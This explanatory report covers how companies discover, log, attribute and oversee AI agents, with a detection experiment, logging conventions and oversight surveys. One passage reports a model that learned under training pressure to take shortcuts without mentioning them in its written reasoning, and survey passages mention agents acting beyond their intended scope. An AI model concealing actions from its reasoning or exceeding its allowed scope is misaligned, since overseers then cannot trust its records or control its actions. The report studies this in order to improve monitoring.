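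At a product launch, CrowdStrike's president said that one of the company's Fortune 500 customers had switched on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents on employees' machines, though it had approved only 300. The agents included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI.

The number of agents a company has depends on what counts as one agent. Microsoft's discovery software counts every combination of user, device and type of agent. If 6,000 developers each use the same three coding tools on one device, they have 18,000 agents, although a security team has only three products to review. A single company with that many agents would have added 24 to Gravitee's average of 36.9 agents per firm. An agent counted as active also may not be in use. On a test machine, Canale and Soulis found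 background services from two AI applications that run whether or not anyone opens the application.

### Where discovery tools look

Discovery software can start with the sign-on system, which records the application, the permissions and the approving employee for each OAuth grant. Reco advises companies to look first at grants with 60 or more days of activity, SC Media reports. Checking these grants finds assistants connected to company email or files, including those the employee has forgotten, but misses agents that sign in with an API key pasted into a script. In the Strata survey, 44% of respondents used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents.

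Network tools compare the addresses in traffic logs with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, and its software cannot discover an application that the catalogue lacks. As Canale and Soulis explain, the network shows that a laptop contacted a model provider but not which program did so. An approved application and a secret script that use the same provider therefore look alike. Network tools also miss models that run entirely on the laptop, and may miss the laptop itself when an employee works from home.

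Software on the laptop, or endpoint, can list installed programs and watch running ones. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, argues that companies have to solve the agent problem at the endpoint. He is largely right about coding agents, but an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud leaves nothing on the laptop. Home-made agents are hard to detect even when they run locally. Claude Code left six kinds of evidence on the machine that Canale and Soulis examined, from its installation folder to its history files. A short Python script that behaved like an agent left two: a connection to a model provider and a command shell (a program that other programs use to run commands).

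### Testing detection on a Windows laptop

Canale and Soulis set out in November 2026 to find such home-made agents. The obvious approach is to look for agent-like behaviour, for instance a program that keeps an internet connection open and runs commands. They argue that this cannot work alone. Let β stand for everything a program does and ι for the names of the program and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if

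β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*)

A detector that uses only β must treat *a* and *b* identically. If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script that downloads software packages, it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the script.

The open-source tool Agent Detector checks whether a program is connected to any of 184 listed AI addresses and whether it also runs commands. It adds evidence from settings, installed software and usage history. It never reads prompts or blocks anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge.

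To test it, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 artificial agents that connected to AI services with invalid keys and sent harmless commands to a shell. They added nine harmless workloads, three of them behavioural twins, and ran everything five times on one laptop. A detection counts in the table if it occurred in most runs.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
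| Behaviour, scripting programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The name-based method was bound to fail because none of the artificial agents was a commercial product. As expected from the argument, the behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works. The test included only 12 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 74% to 100%, and the program found two of those agents in only three out of five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. Most importantly, they scanned within seconds of each agent's start, whereas the program would scan once an hour in a real company.

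Whether Agent Detector recognises an agent can depend on when it scans. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool tells them apart by checking the laptop's temporary record of recently visited domain names, which expires after one to five minutes. It may therefore fail to recognise an agent that opened its connection half an hour earlier. When Canale and Soulis scanned an agent that worked intermittently at 40 random moments, they detected it 15 times. None of the four methods detected an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, or one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. The experiment shows well what different methods miss, but it did not measure how many unknown agents companies have. Canale and Soulis propose a trial across a company's real laptops to find out.

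### Estimating the agents nobody has found

Biologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company can do the same with two lists of agents. Suppose a search of OAuth grants finds 40 agents and a search of network traffic finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The company has found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different agents. Of the 30 in the traffic, the first search had already caught 20, or two thirds. If it caught two thirds of all agents, the 40 it found imply a total of

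40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

so about ten agents remain undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. In practice, most methods find commercial products much more easily than home-made scripts. If a company has 50 products and 50 scripts, and two methods each find 80% of the products and 20% of the scripts, each method finds 40 + 10 = 50 agents. If the methods work independently within each group, the lists share 32 products and 2 scripts, which gives an estimate of 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, when the true number is 100. Agents that neither method can detect, like the one in the virtual machine, do not affect the estimate, however many there are.

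The estimate can also be too high. OAuth records mostly reveal agents in the cloud and endpoint software mostly reveals agents on laptops, so the two lists may hardly overlap even if each is nearly complete for its own type of agent. With 40 and 30 agents and only five in common, the formula gives 240. Failing to recognise the same agent under two names also raises the estimate. A company should therefore match the lists by hand, run the searches in the same week, and make separate estimates for laptop and cloud agents. A low estimate is still useful, since even ten missing agents would disprove a claim that the inventory is complete.

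### What a registry can do

Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones almost unanimously that companies need to start with a registry of each agent's owner, location and status. They also wanted a card for each agent that lists its tools, its connections to other agents and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. Andrew Obadiaru, security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, similarly told Columbus that companies should identify their agents and then map what each can actually reach. The mapping is necessary because an agent that uses its creator's access may have few permissions under its own name.

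Few companies have one authoritative list of their agents. In the Strata survey, 60% used a custom or standalone database, 42% their identity provider and 34% an internal service registry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The figures total more than 100%, so some companies keep several lists, each with its own gaps. Elsayed and Jones suggest that governance software should fill in the cards from the platforms where agents run, which would keep technical details current. CrowdStrike can enrol a newly discovered agent in its identity system without human involvement. The company then has a record of the agent, but people still have to decide whether the business wants it and who should be responsible for it.

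The Australian Signals Directorate's rule of refusing any agent missing from the registry works only when agents sign in under their own identities. If the clerk's reading agent uses the clerk's login, the shared table records the access as the clerk's and allows it. Okta warns that banning shadow AI outright tends to make people hide their use of it, which makes it even less likely to appear in the registry, although Okta's survey did not measure this effect.

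Removing old entries is as important as adding new ones, because a list without retirement fills up with abandoned agents. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with a simple model of all unapproved tools and scripts in a company:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

Here *X* is the stock of tools in a given month, δ the share that disappears each month, φ the share that can create further tools, and σ the number each of those creates a month. *A* is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, each of whom makes ρ new tools a month. If σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the stock grows by 5% a month even if employees add nothing. If the company raises δ to 0.15 and ρ is 0.5, the stock levels off at ten tools per employee once every employee uses unapproved agents.

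The numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so nobody can say whether any company is near the threshold for runaway growth. But companies can partly control δ. Some tools disappear because people stop using them, while someone has to find the rest and switch them off. Only about a fifth of the companies in the Token Security survey had a formal process for doing this.

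## What a usable record of an agent's actions contains

An action is logged if some system stored a record of it when it happened and the deployer can still retrieve that record. An agent can therefore be partly logged. For example, a bank keeps a record of every transfer a payment agent orders, but the model output that led to the order is lost unless the deployer's engineers have set up tracing. Logs also expire, which leaves later investigators with no record to examine. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports an audit of Agentverse, a cloud platform that hosts agents, which found that the platform kept logs only for a rolling window and offered no way to search them.

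A log is usable if someone who was not there can reconstruct the action from it. It must show which agent acted, for whom and on what instruction. It must also show what data the agent read, which model and version it ran on, which tool it called, and the arguments (the values it passed to the tool, such as an amount and an account number). The log must also include the result, the time and a link to the preceding step.

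### The payment agent's trace

Suppose the garden-furniture company traces its payment agent in full. Some details hold for the whole task. The agent signs in under its own account, and every model call goes to the same version of the same model. It acts for the finance manager, whose standing authority covers invoices up to 20,000 euros. The rest of the trace has five spans, shortened here:

| Span | Preceding step | Time | Event | Content |
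|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | m6 | 10:41:46 | Message from the matching agent | Invoice 2291 is in order; pay 18,400 euros |
| p2 | p1 | 10:41:47 | Model call | Output: a request for supplier record 0417 |
| p3 | p2 | 10:41:50 | Tool call to the supplier database | Result: bank account ending in 3306 |
| p4 | p3 | 10:41:51 | Model call | Output: a request for a transfer |
| p5 | p4 | 10:42:00 | Tool call to the bank | Arguments: 18,400 euros, account ending in 3306. Result: accepted |

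Span m6 is the matching agent's last step. Each missing field leaves a different question open:

| Missing field | What the investigator cannot establish |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Which of the programs with access to the bank ordered the transfer |
| Person it acted for | Whose authority the agent used, and whether that authority covered 18,400 euros |
| Instruction | Whether the agent followed its instruction or went beyond it |
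| Data read | Whether the supplier record held the wrong account or the model changed a correct one |
| Model and version | Whether the fault began with a model update, and which other payments it may affect |
| Tool call and arguments | How much the agent asked the bank to send, and to which account |
| Result | Whether the money left |
| Time | Whether the transfer came before or after someone corrected the supplier record |
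| Link to the preceding step | Which message and which invoice led to this transfer |

The data field has to keep each value as the agent read it, because the source record may change later. When the payment went to the supplier's old account, p5 recorded the account number used. Without p3, an investigator can't tell whether the supplier's record held the old number or the model garbled the new one. Somebody has probably corrected the record by then, so checking the database would wrongly suggest that the model made the error. Data lineage covers where the value came from.

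Recording results matters most when something goes wrong partway through an action. If the connection to the bank drops and the agent retries the payment, the log will contain two requests for 18,400 euros. Only the bank's replies show whether the supplier received the money once or twice.

### OpenTelemetry's names for the fields

The matching agent's vendor and the company's own engineers are unlikely to choose the same names for these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software produces and exports traces, logs and measurements, addresses this with agreed names and meanings called "semantic conventions", including a set for generative AI. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* that under these conventions each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span. Spans nest, so p2 to p5 would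 normally sit inside one span for the payment agent's run, and the investigator would work out their order from the times.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* assigns each field a requirement level. On the span for an agent's run, only the names of the operation and the model provider are always required. Software should add the agent's name, identifier and version, and the model's name, when it has them. Counts of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are recommended. The text of messages sent to the model is opt-in, so software leaves it out unless someone turns it on. None of the required, conditionally required or recommended fields names the person for whom the agent acts.

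A trace can therefore comply with the conventions and still be of little use to an investigator. It might show that the payment agent ran for 14 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, but not what anyone asked it to do. The deployer has to turn on recording of message text to capture the instruction, and add its own field to identify who gave it.

The conventions separate the model that the software requested from the one that generated the response, because a request for "gpt-4" may get a response from "gpt-4-0613". An investigator needs the second name, but the conventions only recommend recording it. The recorded provider name can also be wrong, since many companies' models work with OpenAI's interface and the tracing software may record "openai" for all of them.

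The conventions have "Development" status, so their definitions can still change. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of data, lists the changes in each version. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, version 1.40 added a span for retrieving data, and version 1.41 required the name of a tool span to include the tool's name. Each fills a gap in the kind of trace shown above. But version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tracing software not to switch to newer versions by default. A company can therefore easily have both names in its logs, and a search for one will miss the records that use the other.

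In May 2026 Greptime found no public date for a stable version of OpenTelemetry's conventions. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to their own repository, as its *Moved* announces. TrueFoundry, which sells software that routes and records model calls, says that the move came with version 1.42.0 and that the new repository is still in Development. It recommends adopting the conventions while keeping track of versions. This seems right, because a company that waits for a stable version will have no records of what its agents did in the meantime.

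### What researchers record and what they do with it

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It divides the work into three stages: making the records (agent logging), putting them into a form that software can analyse (agent log structuring), and drawing conclusions from them (agent log mining).

Wang and colleagues compare systems' logging on ten criteria, grouped into where a system records, what it records and how. The systems commonly keep inputs, results, timings and task context. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to deliberately attach the permission to it. In the invoice example, the record is therefore most likely to lack the fields that show whose authority the agent used and why it acted.

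What a system can miss depends on how it records. Most of the systems use integrated instrumentation, which is recording code inside the agent or its framework. Others use boundary interception, which records traffic at a point the agent has to pass, such as the gateway to a tool. Code inside the payment agent can capture the instruction and the model's output, but it covers only agents whose builders installed it. A gateway in front of the bank captures every transfer, including those from an agent nobody registered, but generally not the reason for the transfer. The company can use only boundary interception for the matching agent, which came with rented software. Wang and colleagues found few systems that combine both methods.

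Structuring can mean converting records from different sources into one format, summarising them into larger units such as "checked the supplier", or working out which steps depended on which. Wang and colleagues warn that records in the same format may not mean the same thing. For example, the matching agent's vendor might record a payment check as "approved" when the amounts match, while the company's engineers use "approved" for a human signature. A combined table would not show the difference.

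The purposes of log mining fall into four categories in the survey:

- Execution anomaly detection finds runs that depart from normal or expected behaviour.
- Failure diagnosis starts from a known failure and looks for the agent or step responsible.
- Agent execution assessment measures how well a run went, or checks it against a requirement such as the 20,000-euro limit.
- Agent trustworthiness assessment examines how agents behave under attack and whether they leak private information.

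Different analyses need different evidence, so even a large log may lack a field that a particular analysis needs, and analysts cannot reliably reconstruct that field later.

### How many companies can reconstruct an action

Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud and identity security products, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries for its *State of Cloud Security Report 2026*. Two in five organisations said they cannot reconstruct what an AI agent did, rising to 46% in financial services (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*).

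Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, gives the same percentage but words the finding differently, saying the organisations "have been unable" to do it. A company that failed to reconstruct one incident out of 50 would count towards the 40% under Pogorelec's wording, but probably not under Riley's. Either way, the figure is a share of organisations, not of agents' actions. Neither source gives the survey question. The survey dealt largely with agents that write and deploy software, which 99% of respondents said they use. Companies may keep better or worse records of other agents, such as those that pay invoices.

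Of the same respondents, 97% were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI supply chain and applications, while 36% could monitor AI behaviour in production. If everyone answered both questions, at least 61% were confident but could not monitor that behaviour. These answers can be consistent, because "somewhat confident" is a weak claim and a company can secure an application partly by checking it before release. But a confident company may still be unable to explain what an agent did on a particular day.

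Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems, found a similar difference in a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed visibility but did not say they could audit every action. "Every action" is a demanding standard, because a company fails it by logging a single agent badly. The 84% is less informative, because a respondent who sees only a monthly summary could still claim visibility.

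In the Salt Security survey mentioned earlier, only 12.5% of respondents said they fully track what their agents do. The true share of companies that could reconstruct an arbitrary action lies somewhere between 12.5% and the 60% implied by Palo Alto Networks' figure, but it is hard to say where because respondents in these surveys didn't have to prove their answers. A company could easily test itself by picking a past agent action at random and checking whether its security team can fill in the nine fields.

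### Shared credentials and separate identities

When a program signs in to a database or a bank, that system records the identity tied to the program's credential. A password or API key proves only that the caller has it, so an entry under a shared key could come from anyone who holds it. An investigator may be able to rule out some holders by time or network address, but two agents on the same server will look identical.

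Estimates of how often agents share credentials range from 21% of organisations in Okta's survey to 45.6% in Gravitee's, though the questions differed. The problem also arises when an agent uses one person's identity. Riley reports that 53% of respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey said agent activity is logged under a developer's identity or personal access token (a key that stands in for the developer's password). Pogorelec describes the same figure as the share of engineers who log agents' actions this way. Outside software development, agents built in customer databases and project trackers also often run on employees' credentials, according to research by the vendor Nudge Security reported in Markovic (2026), *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*.

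Borrowed identities can mislead investigators more than shared ones, because an entry under a developer's name seems to show who acted, while one under a shared account at least looks ambiguous. As Riley points out, investigators then have to separate what the person did from what the agent did before they can start dealing with the damage. Borrowed identities probably help explain why 40% of organisations cannot reconstruct an agent's actions, but neither source reports how far the 53% and the 40% overlap, and the two groups could in principle have no members in common.

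The remedy is to give each agent its own credential and to record separately the person it acts for. When the finance manager delegates a task to the payment agent, the company's sign-on system can issue a short-lived token that carries both names. The bank gateway checks the token and writes "payment agent, for the finance manager" in its log. Wang and colleagues describe a similar research system. It sends agents' calls through a shared gateway, which links each action to the delegation and authorisation behind it.

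Separate credentials also help a company stop an agent. Withdrawing a shared key cuts off everything else that uses it, so security and engineering teams have to arrange replacements first. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 60% of organisations still needed manual work to revoke non-human identities' access, and replacing or revoking a compromised developer credential took an average of 2.5 days. If the payment agent has its own key, the company can withdraw that key without locking out the engineer who built the agent.

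Giving each agent its own identity means managing a large number of identities. Another Palo Alto Networks study, reported in Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, found that organisations have an average of 109 machine identities for every human one and expect the number of AI agents to grow by 85% in a year. Most organisations could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access. Some platforms also make it difficult to keep agents separate. On Agentverse each agent has its own address, but Dey and Viradecha found that the platform stores secrets such as API keys per customer account, so one agent's keys are not isolated from the customer's other agents.

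A separate identity proves only which credential acted. If an attacker inserts a false instruction into the payment agent's input, the log will correctly list the payment agent as the actor. Only the instruction field can show that the order came from somewhere else.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

Even when a record includes every field and attributes every action, somebody still has to find the fault, and an agent's trace can be very long. Researchers have tested whether language models can find it. Wang and colleagues list two datasets from 2025: TRAIL, which contains agent traces with the errors marked, and Who&When, which has become a standard test for multi-agent systems.

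Who&When contains 184 failed runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, a 2026 paper that uses the dataset, explains that two agent systems, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, produced them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each run has a label for the decisive error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task precisely. A failed run is a sequence of outputs

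*H* = (*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ)

and *e* is the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. A method reads *H* and predicts a step *ê*. Its step accuracy is the probability that *ê* = *e*. Its agent accuracy is the probability that the agent at step *ê* is the one that made the mistake. The second measure is more forgiving, because a method can pick the wrong step and still land on the right agent.

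*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reported that EMFA, a new method that models how errors spread from one step to later ones, was the most accurate of the methods it compared at identifying the step responsible for a failure. However, all the methods were markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. A language model that screened the log directly found the right agent in 53.45% of runs from hand-built systems and the right step in 18.97%. For runs from algorithm-designed systems, the figures were 42.06% and 29.35%.

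A random guess in a run of 50 steps would be right 2% of the time, so 19% is progress. It is still wrong four times out of five, which is far too often for a company that wants to know whom to blame or what to repair. *DeFA* (2026) also counts predictions within one or three steps of the correct step, which might be precise enough for an investigator and would save hours of reading.

The benchmark has only 184 runs, so a few lucky answers can change the ranking, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its mistakes may not resemble those of current agents. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers took successful runs, inserted one controlled error in each, and kept only those in which the error caused a failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, whereas the original benchmark's labels rest on judgement after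 the fact. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The raw data also included construction details that revealed where the errors were, which *BLADE* (2026) removed before testing its own method and seven others.

The definition also assumes that some step was wrong. In the case of the outdated bank account, the reading, matching and payment agents all worked correctly with the data they had, but a method that has to select a faulty step would still select one.

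Wang and colleagues describe a more reliable approach, in which the investigator tests a suspected cause. A system called DoVer changes the suspected message, instruction or plan and reruns the rest of the task. The garden-furniture company could put the new account number into p3, replace the bank with a harmless copy, and see whether the payment agent then pays the right account. Since the same input can lead to different actions, the company would need several runs with each number. The method is expensive, and impossible where nobody can restore or imitate the systems the agent used.

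### When the recorded reasoning leaves out the reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a deployer may be able to log that text, which appears to explain why the agent acted. Suppose that between p3 and p4 the payment agent's model had written that the supplier record matched the invoice. An investigator would naturally take this to be why the agent ordered the transfer.

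A model's written reasoning can leave out actions it took. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had at least partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so anyone who judged it by that text would have overestimated the improvement.

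Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so 36.4% is not an estimate for products on the market. The lower figure, 11.2%, may matter more to a deployer, because it still means that about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. A deployer usually cannot check how a provider trained its model, so it cannot know which figure is closer to the rate for its own agents.

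Recorded reasoning is still worth keeping. If the model writes that it will skip the check on the supplier's account to save time, the investigator has good evidence that it did. Reasoning that doesn't mention skipping the check is only weak evidence that the agent ran it. Tool calls are better evidence, because a trace without a call to the supplier database shows that the agent never looked, even if the model wrote that it had.

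Software that fills in missing reasoning deserves more suspicion. Wang and colleagues discuss Watson, a system that reconstructs plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The reconstructed reasoning may help an engineer form a hypothesis, but the agent never produced it, so a log that stores it should label it as inferred.

### The case against logging everything

A full trace contains a copy of everything the agent reads. For an agent in human resources, that includes medical certificates and complaints about managers, and the people who maintain the logs may not have been allowed to see the originals. Checking only the agent's final output does not reveal how much private material has accumulated. Wang and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a study showing that agents can pass sensitive information to each other in internal messages even when it does not appear in the final output.

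The usual reply is to store the outline of a trace separately from its content. The company can keep the times, identities, tool names and links for a long time, and put the text in a restricted store that deletes it sooner. It can also record which version of a document the agent read instead of copying the document, if it keeps old versions. An investigator loses some detail after the text is deleted, but can still establish who acted and when.

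Secrets are a harder problem. If a coding agent opens a settings file that contains an API key, the key ends up in the trace. Anyone who can read the trace can then use the key to act under the agent's identity, which undermines the attribution the log was meant to establish. Filters can remove keys before storage, but only those in familiar formats. Credentials that expire within minutes are a better defence, because a copied key soon stops working.

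Storage costs grow faster than one might expect. At each step the orchestration layer usually sends the model the whole history of the task, so a naive log stores the early steps again and again. If each of *n* steps adds *t* tokens, the logged inputs come to

*t* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

If a record saves the agent's full context at every step, a task with 50 steps that each add 1,000 tokens takes 1,275,000 tokens of storage, although the task produces only 50,000 tokens of new content. Saving only what is new at each step removes most of that storage without losing information.

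Companies can also delete traces they do not need. Siddharth and colleagues built an agent at IBM that recommends which traces to prune and asks the user before it applies a policy. Random sampling works for measuring average response times but is a bad choice for investigations. If a company keeps a random 10% of its traces and a fault affects five payments, the chance of keeping a trace of at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Keeping every trace that ended in an error would miss the transfer to the outdated bank account, because the bank accepted it. A better rule is to keep the full trace whenever an agent moves money, changes a record or sends something outside the company.

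Wang and colleagues propose that researchers decide what to keep more systematically, by withholding one type of record at a time and seeing which analyses fail. This would identify the smallest set of evidence each purpose needs. Until someone has done this for common business tasks, deployers have to rely on judgement. It is safer for them to keep too much and delete the excess later, because they cannot recreate records they never kept.

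Some contracts instead let the customer switch off the model provider's logging. Companies have good reason to want this, since it keeps their confidential data off another firm's servers. It limits only the provider's copy, so the garden-furniture company can still store each request from its payment agent before it leaves and each response when it arrives. The company cannot do the same for the matching agent, whose model calls run between the purchasing software's vendor and that vendor's own model provider. To get those records, it would have to ask for them when negotiating the software contract.

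## Who watches the records and who can intervene

A complete trace of a wrong payment helps an investigator but does not prevent another. Preventing another requires both monitoring the agent and oversight by a named person who can act on the records.

That person can step in before or after the agent acts. Approval means the agent waits for a person to accept an action, while review means a person checks the result later. The garden-furniture company requires approval for invoices above 20,000 euros. It would also be using review if the finance manager checked the smaller payments every Friday. Approval can prevent a wrong payment but delays all the correct ones, whereas review causes no delay but can only limit or repair the damage.

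### The dashboard, the rubber stamp and the late alert

Suppose the company's engineers build a dashboard that turns red when the payment agent uses a different bank account from the one on the invoice. The engineer responsible for it then changes jobs, and nobody takes over. Software still checks every payment, so the company could tell a pollster that it monitors the agent. But monitoring requires somebody to notice problems, and with nobody looking at the screen, the dashboard only records them. A simple test for any dashboard is to ask who last acted on something it showed, and when.

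A named approver who could refuse requests but accepts them all provides oversight only on paper. The workload can make this likely. If checking a payment takes three minutes and the agents submit 300 a day, checking them all takes 15 hours. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, calls the result consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit it by sending someone login prompts until they approve one, and constant permission requests from agents create the same habit. Approval may then be worse than nothing, because the log names a person who agreed to a payment without reading the request.

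A high acceptance rate does not prove that an approver is careless. If one payment in 500 is wrong, a perfect approver accepts 99.8% of payments. The company can test approvers by inserting requests it knows are wrong. If it inserts ten, someone who catches half of such errors has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing them all. But even a careful approver can judge only what is on the screen. If the request shows the supplier's name and 18,400 euros but not the age of the bank details, the payment to the outdated account looks fine.

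When an alert arrives after the payment has left, monitoring has worked but oversight of that payment has failed. In the trace of invoice 2291, 14 seconds passed between the matching agent's message and the bank's acceptance. If *d* is the time it takes to notice a problem, *r* the time to decide and respond, and *w* the time until the action becomes irreversible, an intervention can prevent the harm only if

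*d* + *r* < *w*

Few companies could manage that in 14 seconds. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells API security software. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 32% said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% would need hours and manual steps, 8% would notice only at a scheduled review, and 4% would notice only after measurable damage.

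A company can also lengthen *w*, for example by having the bank hold the agent's transfers until five o'clock. A finance officer who reads the alert at lunchtime can then cancel the transfer to the old account before the money moves, and nobody has to approve each payment. Without a hold, the officer can still use a late alert to stop the next payment to the same account.

### When to relax approval

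Humans need not approve every agent action indefinitely. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its report *Reimagine 2026*. It advises companies to start with human approval, give an agent more freedom once it proves reliable, and keep the option to withdraw that freedom, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*.

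Proving an agent reliable takes a long record. If an agent makes 500 payments in a row without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval if the payments are independent and similar. At 300 payments a day, that would be almost two wrong payments a day. The record's accuracy also depends on the approver who compiled it, since an error that nobody noticed counts as a success.

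AWS also recommends setting security limits outside the agent, because the agent might misread or work around rules in its own instructions. If the bank enforces a payment agent's 20,000-euro cap, the limit holds even when nobody is watching and doesn't depend on the model obeying its prompt. Some companies decide in advance where they need a person. The Brazilian bank Bradesco classifies each AI project by its use of personal data, its need for human involvement, and whether it works in real time or in batches. Each combination has its own risk level and controls.

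### Surveys on who is responsible

Splunk, a Cisco company that sells observability software, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering for its *State of Observability 2026*. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of them said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns and is accountable for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it.

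These two answers describe different problems. People who say another team is responsible believe the job has an owner. An engineer would truthfully give this answer if the security department watched the agents, and that arrangement might work well. The 38% is therefore better evidence of neglect, although even a defined owner may not check the records.

In the same survey, 85% considered visibility into hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) important, and 58% said their organisation could monitor for them effectively. So at least 27% considered this visibility important but did not report effective monitoring. Hallucinations are hard to monitor because a trace may show that an agent gave a phone number without showing that the number was invented. Someone has to check the number against a reliable source.

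The figure was much lower in Gravitee's June 2026 poll of 750 technology executives, where Mitchell reports that only 7% of organisations had named a single person accountable for their agents' behaviour. A company with a different owner for each agent would have to answer no, though its arrangement may be better, since someone who owns one payment agent is more likely to understand it. But few companies seem to have an owner for each agent either. In the Zenity-sponsored survey described earlier, only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

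Even a person named as responsible for agents may lack the power to refuse a deployment. Eight in ten organisations in the Gravitee poll reported pressure to deploy agents before security was fully in place, and more than a third of respondents said it came from the boardroom. Companies that had assigned responsibility also gave it to different roles, such as chief information officer, chief data officer or chief product officer.

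For the IT consultancy Avanade, the polling company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that 25% of the companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly reported losing visibility, control or agent permissions. This answer combines three problems, so some companies may have lost control of an agent they could still see. Pogorelec gives no comparable figure for companies that moved slowly, so the result cannot show that speed was the cause.

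The Avanade survey also illustrates why companies find approval difficult. Of its respondents, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation, but 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Adding signatures would meet the second demand but not the demand for speed.

EMA's survey for Cequence found the largest difference between confidence and practice. Of its respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they limited agents' access to the task. So at least 61% were confident without setting that limit. Some of them may have had good reason, because 38.1% of all respondents gave broad access but reviewed it periodically. Confidence was harder to justify for the nearly 11% who gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them and the almost 9% who had no consistent process.

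The 33% figure is the share of organisations whose agents have minimal access, although Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, described it as a share of agents. With 202 respondents, its margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points. Barr's explanation for the confidence is plausible. He says people follow an approval procedure and assume that this makes the agent secure, though nothing enforces the limits once it is running. Only 34.2% of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted an action.

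The survey also found that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment at 67.8% of organisations. EMA's report treats this as a sign that governance is brought in late. It could equally mean that reviewers did their job, since a review that never stops anything provides little oversight.

In the same survey, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. SecureWorld reports that "of those", 29% suffered measurable impact and 36% caught a near-miss. Both figures are almost certainly percentages of all respondents, because they add up to 65%. If so, about 45% of the organisations with such an incident suffered measurable impact.

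### Why responsibility splits

An agent's work crosses departmental boundaries. In the garden-furniture company, engineers built the payment agent and can change it. The infrastructure team runs the servers and stores the logs, and the security team can withdraw the agent's credentials. Only the finance department knows whether the supplier has changed banks, so a security analyst who sees the transfer has no reason to suspect a mistake, and a finance officer who would recognise it cannot see the trace or stop the agent.

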